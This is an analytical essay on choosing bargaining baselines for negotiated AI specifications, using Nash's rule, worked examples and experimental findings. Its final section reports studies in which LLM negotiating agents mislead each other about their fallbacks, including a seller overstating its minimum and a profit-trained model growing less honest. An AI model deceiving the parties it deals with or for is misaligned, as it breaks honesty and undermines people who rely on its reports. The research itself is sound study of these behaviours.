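Parties could also negotiate the content of the specification directly. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a contract that sets how large a disparity between groups the system may show, how much weight harm receives, and how much accuracy the parties will give up for fairness. System designers currently almost always set such terms alone.

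The paper compares four negotiation procedures in simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. One procedure narrows the terms using the stakeholders' median positions and then applies Nash bargaining. It reached agreement in every round, whereas requiring unanimity never produced an agreement. Total satisfaction under the combined procedure was 4.06, compared with 2.54 under Nash bargaining alone.

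Total satisfaction is an odd test of Nash's rule, because the rule maximises the product of gains. With fallbacks of zero, it selects satisfaction levels of 4 and 4 over levels of 9 and 1, although the second pair has the larger total. The simulations show that median positions can help stakeholders agree, but not that real stakeholders would consider the result fairer.

Designers may also adopt a bargaining solution without meaning to. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats the groups affected by a prediction model as bargainers and argues that different methods for making such models fair implicitly apply different bargaining solutions.

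### Five candidate baselines

Designers who use a bargaining rule can choose from at least five baselines, which require very different things of the world model.

| Baseline | What the world model has to estimate |
|---|---|
| The world without the system | How events would unfold for each party if nobody deployed it |
| A minimal safe fallback policy | What each party would get with a simple backup system in control |
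| What each party could do alone | Which separate systems the parties would build, and how these would interact |
| Each party's worst outcome | The lowest utility each party could get from any policy under consideration |
| Each party's minimum threshold | Only whether a policy meets the thresholds, which the parties supply |

The world without the system is the natural baseline if the parties could decide not to build it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats whether to build the system as the first decision stakeholders should make together, before any about data or training. This baseline is hard to estimate over a long period. In davidad's plan, the main policy might run for decades, and a forecast of the world without it would have to include the other AI systems built in that time.

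A fallback policy is easier to model, and a safe system may need one anyway. An operator can't just switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has a more limited specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. The designers already have to analyse what the backup does, so they could use the results as a baseline.

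If the backup sets the baseline, whoever designs it also influences how the parties share the benefits of the main policy. Suppose the backup controller for an electricity grid would cut power to the south first. This lowers the south's baseline, so Nash's rule gives the south less under the main policy too, even if the backup never runs.

What the parties could do alone matters when each has a realistic alternative to cooperation. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties that might build one AI system to serve both. If they cannot agree on its policy, they may obtain separate systems that compete with each other. A couple could end up with household robots that work against each other, and two nations could enter an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe.

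To estimate this baseline, the world model has to predict how rivals would respond to one another. Researchers can do this for small, well-defined problems. The method in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) trains a model with several competing objectives. It first finds an approximate competitive equilibrium, in which each objective is pursued separately, and uses the results as the disagreement point. It then searches for a solution that improves on that point for every objective. Nobody can calculate the outcome of an arms race with similar confidence.

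The parties may disagree about what would happen without an agreement. Critch shows that when two parties have different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. If one nation expects to get 7 of 10 units by competing and the other expects 5, no division of the 10 units looks worthwhile to both. They would reject cooperation even if an accurate world model predicted that competing would bring them only 6 and 1.

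Using each party's worst outcome as the baseline requires no forecast of a world without the system, but it requires a search through every policy under consideration. It also lets policies that nobody would choose affect the result. If someone adds a policy that would be terrible for one party, that party's baseline falls, and Nash's rule gives that party less. Nash's condition that removing unchosen deals should not change the outcome holds only if the disagreement point stays the same.

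With thresholds, the parties do work that the world model would otherwise do. A stakeholder might base her threshold on the system already in use, or on whatever else she thinks her organisation would deploy, in which case she makes the forecast herself. Nash's rule also gives her a reason to exaggerate. When two parties divide a fixed total benefit, each unit she adds to her threshold gets her an extra half unit, until the two thresholds together exceed the total.

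### How the Nash choice moves when only the baseline changes

Suppose two regions, North and South, share an AI system that manages their electricity grid and creates 10 units of benefit. Each region's utility is proportional to the units it receives. The designers can choose a policy that divides the 10 units in any way that gives South at least 2, which it needs to keep its hospitals running. The fallbacks in the table are invented, but each plausibly answers a different question about the two regions.

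| Baseline | North's fallback | South's fallback | North's share | South's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world without the system | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| The backup controller | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A separate system for each region | 6 | 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Each region's worst outcome | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Each region's stated minimum | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In each row, both regions gain the same amount over their fallbacks (3 units each in the first row). North's share ranges from 4 to 7.5 units across the five rows, although the grid, the available policies and the regions' preferences stay the same.

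In each row, both regions do better than that row's baseline, so the designers could truthfully tell them so. But a gain over one baseline may be a loss compared with another. If the designers use the backup controller as the baseline, North gets 5 units, although it could get 6 by building its own system. If they use separate systems, South gets 2.5 units, half of its stated minimum of 5. No division could give North 6 units and South 5.

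Errors in the world model affect the division only if they change the gap between the two fallbacks. If the model overestimates both by 1 unit, the shares remain the same. If it overestimates only North's by 1 unit, half a unit moves from South to North. The model's estimate of each fallback still has to be roughly right, or the designers won't know whether both regions gain.

The world model will often give a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose it predicts that, without the system, North would get between 1 and 5 units and South would get 1. A cautious verifier can require at least 5 units for North, which covers every value in the range. But Nash's rule gives North 5 units if its fallback is 1 and 7 if its fallback is 5, so the bargaining solver needs another rule for choosing a single fallback from the range.

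The choice of bargaining rule also matters, but perhaps less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which one person's utility is proportional to her share, the other's is the square root of his, and both fallbacks are zero. With 10 units to divide, Nash's rule would give the first person 6.67 units and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule 6.18. These differ by about half a unit, while North's highest and lowest shares in the table differ by 3.5 units.

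The bargaining baseline can also conflict with the default utility used to define harm. Suppose the specification forbids harm and sets North's default at 5 units. If the solver uses each region's worst outcome as the baseline, it selects a policy that gives North only 4. Other policies would have given North more, so this policy harms North under the definition suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, and the verifier should reject it. If the default were 5 for each region, only the even split would pass, whichever baseline the solver used.

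## What the experiments imply for choosing that baseline

None of the bargaining experiments tested an AI specification. The subjects bargained for themselves, mostly in pairs and over small sums of money. An AI specification could affect many parties for decades, on terms worked out by a computer. Any advice for designers based on these laboratory results is therefore an inference.

### Three ways to use the same baseline

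Suppose an AI policy can divide 10 units of benefit between two parties in any proportion, and the designers have already set each party's baseline. They still have to decide how much the baseline should affect the division. Nash's rule gives it full weight. Under deal-me-out, the baseline is only a floor, so each party gets 5 units unless its own baseline is higher, in which case it gets exactly its baseline. Designers could also copy the laboratory subjects and move only half as far from an equal split as Nash's rule would.

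| Baselines | Nash's rule | Floor only | Halved response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6.5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| 6 and 1 | 7.5 | 6 | 6.25 |
| 8 and 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The amounts are the first party's share. In the last row, the halved response gives the first party 7 units, one fewer than it would have without a deal. With baselines d₁ and d₂, its share under the halved response is 5 + (d₁ − d₂)/4, which is less than d₁ whenever d₁ exceeds (20 − d₂)/3, or 6.67 if d₂ is zero. The halved response therefore also needs a floor. With a floor, it gives the first party 8 units in the last row, the same as the floor-only rule.

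A floor on its own leaves no room for error. With baselines of 8 and 0, the first party gains nothing from the deal, and the second party keeps the whole surplus of 2. If the world model's estimate of the first party's fallback is half a unit too low, that party loses by taking part. Nash's rule would give it a margin of one unit. Designers who prefer a floor could set it slightly above the estimate, for example at 8.5.

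### Less weight requires a second reference point

All three rules choose the deal with the largest product of gains, but they measure gains from different points. The halved response is the result of Nash's rule if the designers first halve both baselines, from 4 and 1 to 2 and 0.5, which gives 5.75. The floor-only rule measures gains from zero and excludes any deal that leaves a party below its baseline.

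Money has an obvious zero but utility does not, so the designers have to choose one for a policy that affects health, income and privacy. Suppose they add 2 to every utility number on the first party's scale, including its baseline of 4. This changes neither the party's preferences nor the division under Nash's rule. But its share, measured in the original units, falls from 5.75 to 5.25 under the halved response and from 5 to 4 under the floor-only rule. Designers who give the baseline less weight than Nash's rule does therefore have to justify their choice of zero as well as the baseline.

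The strategic models suggest measuring gains from what the parties receive during endless bargaining or after a forced breakdown, and using outside options only to set a minimum. In the example of two regions sharing an electricity grid, North gets 3 units and South 1 without the system, while separate systems would give them 6 and 1. If today's arrangements continue while the regions talk, and North can leave at any time to build its own system, gains should be measured from 3 and 1. Splitting them equally gives North 6 units and South 4, which just meets North's minimum of 6. Measuring gains from the separate systems instead would give North 7.5.

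The difference of 1.5 units depends on how the regions would end up with separate systems. If North would have to choose to leave, the experiments on outside options support using its 6 units only as a floor. If separate systems would follow automatically when the talks reached a deadline without agreement, the 6 units would be a disagreement payoff, and in theory they would carry full weight.

### The case for giving the baseline less weight

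People may refuse terms they consider too unequal, even when they would gain from them. Many of the failures in Navarro and Veszteg's chicken-farm experiment involved such refusals. In davidad's plan, stakeholders vote on the policy that the solver selects. With baselines of 6 and 1, Nash's rule gives the second party 2.5 units, a gain of 1.5, but that party might vote against the policy because the other gets 7.5. The halved response would offer the second party 3.75.

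But the first party can also refuse, and the halved response cuts its gain from 1.5 units to 0.25, which may be too little to justify the risk of handing control to an AI system. Making the terms more acceptable to one party makes them less acceptable to the other, and the experiments do not show which party would be more likely to refuse.

Critics might fairly object that Nash's rule passes on the whole of an existing inequality, but it doesn't magnify that inequality when the total to divide is fixed. With 10 units to divide and baselines of 6 and 1, the shares are 7.5 and 2.5, so the gap stays at 5. The rule proposed by Esteban and Sákovics does widen the gap. If fighting over any sum would always leave the parties with gains in the ratio 6 to 1, their rule divides the 10 units in that ratio too, into about 8.6 and 1.4.

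Laboratory subjects usually passed on only part of it, but they did not necessarily think this was right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common assumption that an AI system can read people's values from their choices. Many systems that learn from human behaviour assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, using the same formula as the model of random error in bargaining. Such a system might watch a favoured player ask for half in the Nash demand game and infer that she values equality, when she was only afraid that the two demands would be incompatible. The paper cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. The same behaviour can fit a sensible account of someone's goals and mistakes, or an absurd one in which she tries to get what she least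 wants.

A bargaining solver picks one policy for everybody, so it has no counterpart to the fear that demands will clash, and designers have no reason to copy the weak response in the demand game. Free bargaining, where people responded more strongly, is the better comparison. With baselines of 4 and 1, the combined effect of 0.675 among the 2018 agreements gives the first party 6.01 units instead of 5.75.

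The response was stronger still when one player was dominant, meaning that their fallback exceeded half the cake. If the baselines are 8 and 0, and parties with equal baselines would split equally, the estimate of 0.870 for free-bargaining agreements gives the first party about 8.5 units. This is only a rough guide, since just 52 free-bargaining pairs had a dominant player. The halved response would give the first party 7, which is less than they would get with no deal, and this is also the case where it fits people's behavior worst.

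The floor has better support, because equal splits nearly disappeared in Aberdeen once they would have cost one side money, and the theories of outside options and disagreement payoffs both predict that nobody will accept less than their fallback. Above the floor, the experiments show that people often settle for less than Nash's rule would give them, but they don't justify any particular weight for a designer to use.

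### What people judge to be a good compromise

Researchers can find out what people endorse more directly by asking them about deals in which they have no stake. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to advise an imaginary health department by choosing the best compromise from three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal would save one group $1 per medical visit and the other two groups $101 each, and another would save every group $51. The three savings have a larger sum under the first proposal (203 against 153) but a far larger product under the second (132,651 against 10,201).

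When one proposal had the largest product and another had the largest total, participants chose the largest product in 116 of 216 answers and the largest total in 37. With charts, they chose the largest product in 145 to 165 of 216 answers, depending on which charts they saw. One chart showed the product as the volume of a box and another showed the total as an area, and participants favoured the product with either. The charts mattered because the task was hard. Without them, participants picked the proposal that had both the largest product and the largest total in only 56 of 132 control answers.

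This is good evidence for multiplying benefits instead of adding them, but it provides little evidence about unequal baselines, because Moore and colleagues never varied the disagreement point. They set it at 1 for every group, the lowest outcome any proposal could bring, but measured gains from zero when calculating the products they compared.

Suppose the two groups who could save $101 each were certain to save $60 each if the department did nothing, while the other group would save nothing. The equal proposal, which saves each group $51, would then leave those two groups $9 worse off than if the department did nothing. Of the two proposals, Nash's rule could therefore select only the one that saves them $101 each and the other group $1. Nobody asked the participants whether they would still prefer the equal proposal in this case.

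They could therefore have preferred the larger product mainly because they like even outcomes. Moore and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by subtracting a penalty for inequality from the total. When the two methods favoured different proposals, participants preferred the one with the largest product, whatever the size of the penalty. But the disagreement point was the same for every group in these comparisons too. With unequal baselines, Nash's rule can favour a very uneven division, which people who like even outcomes might reject.

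*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the affected people would reach under ideal conditions. Simulating a whole negotiation can take a lot of resources, so a system might sometimes follow a simple rule instead. The system would pick the method that maximizes the expected product of gains minus a penalty for the resources the method uses.

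They count these gains from a "non-cooperative baseline", but they also define a contract as an agreement that each person expects to be better than their best outside option. An agreement can improve on the baseline without meeting this definition. For the electricity grid, a division of 5.5 units for North and 4.5 for South improves on the world without the system, where the regions get 3 and 1, but it is not a contract if North could get 6 with a system of its own. As in the strategic models, the outside option sets a minimum, while the non-cooperative baseline determines how to count the gains.

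The baseline in this formula also affects how much effort the system puts in. Suppose a simple rule would give two parties 2 units each above their baselines, and a simulated negotiation would give them 3 each. The formula subtracts 0.5 for the effort of applying the rule and 4 for the effort of simulating the negotiation. The rule scores 2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the negotiation scores 3 × 3 − 4 = 5, so the system negotiates. If both baselines are 1.5 units higher, the scores fall to −0.25 and −1.75, and the system follows the rule, even though the negotiation would still give each party one more unit for the same effort. An error in the baseline can therefore lead the system to choose a worse method, even if the error is the same for both parties and wouldn't change how Nash's rule divides a fixed total.

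### Threats and inflated baselines

Once the parties know that a baseline affects their shares, they have a reason to change it. Under Nash's rule, a party gains half a unit by raising its own baseline by one unit or by lowering the other party's by one. If the solver counts threats when it sets the baseline, a party can raise its share by 1 unit by threatening an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 unit and the other party's by 3.

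In 1953, Nash extended his bargaining theory to let each party choose a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The solution measures each party's gains relative to what it would get if both threats were carried out. At the *threat point*, neither party could get a better final deal by choosing a different threat.

Treutlein (2023) gives an example in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* with two players who would get 3 each if both pursued their own interests. With these payoffs as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives each of them 4. But the second player can also choose an action that would lower the first player's payoff by 6, to −3, and her own by 1, to 2. With that outcome as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first player then gets less than the 3 he would get if nobody bargained, even though the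 second player never has to carry out her threat.

Treutlein raises two objections to using the threat point. First, it assumes that people can commit to actions they would not want to carry out, which they often cannot do. Second, it rewards coercion, which Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to. The first objection may be weaker for parties that use AI, since they might program a system to carry out a threat automatically.

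The designers of a specification can tell the solver to ignore threats, but they first have to identify which actions are threats. Treutlein notes that the difference between extortion and a fair trade depends on a default outcome. If North says it will stop exporting electricity to South unless the two reach an agreement, this is a threat when exports are the default, and merely the end of a favour when they are not.

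Giving the baseline less weight reduces the reward for manipulating it in some cases and raises it in others. The table shows how much a party gains by changing a baseline by one unit. The last column shows the gain when a floor is added to the halved response.

| Manipulation | Nash's rule | Floor only | Halved response with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party raises its own baseline from 4 to 5 (the other's is 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
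| First party lowers the other's baseline from 1 to 0 (its own is 4) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| First party raises its own baseline from 6 to 7 (the other's is 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second party lowers the other's baseline from 7 to 6 (its own is 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

With a floor, a party gains nothing by raising its baseline as long as both baselines stay at or below half the total. Once its baseline exceeds half, it gains twice as much from raising it further as it would under Nash's rule. That party then has more reason to strengthen its alternative, and the other party has more reason to sabotage it.

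People may try to improve their baseline even when there is no reward for doing so. In Morita and Servátka's experiment, many sellers bought small outside options that, on average, cost more than they returned. It is safer to set the baseline using information from before the parties knew how the designers would use it. A floor based on people's previous standard of living is safer in this respect than a forecast, because people can't change how they lived before, though they can misreport it.

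Parties can also change their bargaining strength by choosing which AI agents negotiate for them. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) describes two parties who each choose a costly or a cheap model to negotiate a contract. The second party can also give its agent a market-price tool, which makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power towards that party. Each party does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second also does best with the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, whereas they would have got 3.91 and 4.23 with costly models and no tool.

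Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a platform could step in before the agents meet, for example by banning the tool. In their example, the ban raises the parties' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the second party's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85, so that party could object that the ban leaves it below its baseline.

With three or more parties, the designers also have to consider what groups could do without the others. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each acts alone. A joint policy could raise these to 6, 6 and 17. But the first two players could get 8 each by cooperating without the third, who would be left with 5. Reducing the third player's baseline from 15 to 5 moves Nash's choice to 7, 7 and 11, but the first two could still do better without the third. A floor for each party does not prevent a group from leaving, so designers who want a stable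 agreement would need floors for groups as well.

### AI agents that bargain for people

If the parties send AI agents to negotiate a specification, how those agents respond to a fallback will affect the terms. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. Pairs of language-model agents bargained over goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds, exchanging messages and price offers. Each agent's fallback was to trade on the open market, at a price drawn anew for each trial. The buyer could always pay more than the seller could get elsewhere, so every pair could gain from a deal.

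The experiment covered five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When both agents knew both market prices, nearly all pairs agreed. For every model, the average price differed from the price Nash's rule predicts by no more than 7 per cent of the surplus. For GPT-5.5, the difference was about 0.1 per cent of the surplus.

An average cannot establish that the agents responded fully to their fallbacks. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's market price ranged from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's from $2.10 to $3.00. Suppose the agents ignored these prices and always agreed on $2.10. Nash's rule predicts $1.70 when the market prices are $1.20 and $2.20, and $2.50 when they are $2.00 and $3.00, so the agreed price would be 40 cents too high in the first case and 40 cents too low in the second. Since the draws are symmetric, such errors cancel out on average. Measuring the response would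 require estimating the effect of each market price on the agreed price separately, as Anbarci and Feltovich did with disagreement payoffs. Nash's rule predicts that a 10-cent rise in either market price raises the agreed price by 5 cents.

An earlier experiment, *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), found almost no response. It had four small GPT models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Across six scenarios, the instructions varied how good each side's alternative was and how much time pressure it faced. With background information about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer had the strong position. Because time pressure varied along with the alternatives, the experiment does not isolate the effect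 of the alternatives, but the nearly constant prices are evidence that these models made little use of either.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agents accurately modelled what the other side wanted, but this did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements, more than what the two sides valued did. A party could therefore lose much of the benefit of a good baseline if either side's agent opens with the wrong number.

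Agreements between AI agents also can't replace evidence about what people would accept. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares people and language models in the same trading game. The 2025 experiment found that people made concessions because of fairness norms, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Total gains could look similar even though people and models reached them differently.

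AI agents also mislead each other about their fallbacks, which is a problem for designers who rely on them to report their parties' baselines. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another AI model rate the honesty of agents that knew both market prices while the other side knew only its own. The average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one trial in which neither side knew the other's market price, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one.

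These tactics did not work well. When only the seller was informed, Opus 4.7 buyers got 69 per cent of the surplus, the opposite of what theory predicts. But training can make an agent both more effective and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the surplus in the condition they had trained for, and their honesty scores fell.

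Sellers trained with one method pushed the average price above what the buyers would have paid on the open market, so the untrained buyers did worse on average than if they had refused to deal. A verifier that enforced a floor on the buyer's payoff would have blocked those deals if it had known the buyer's true market price.
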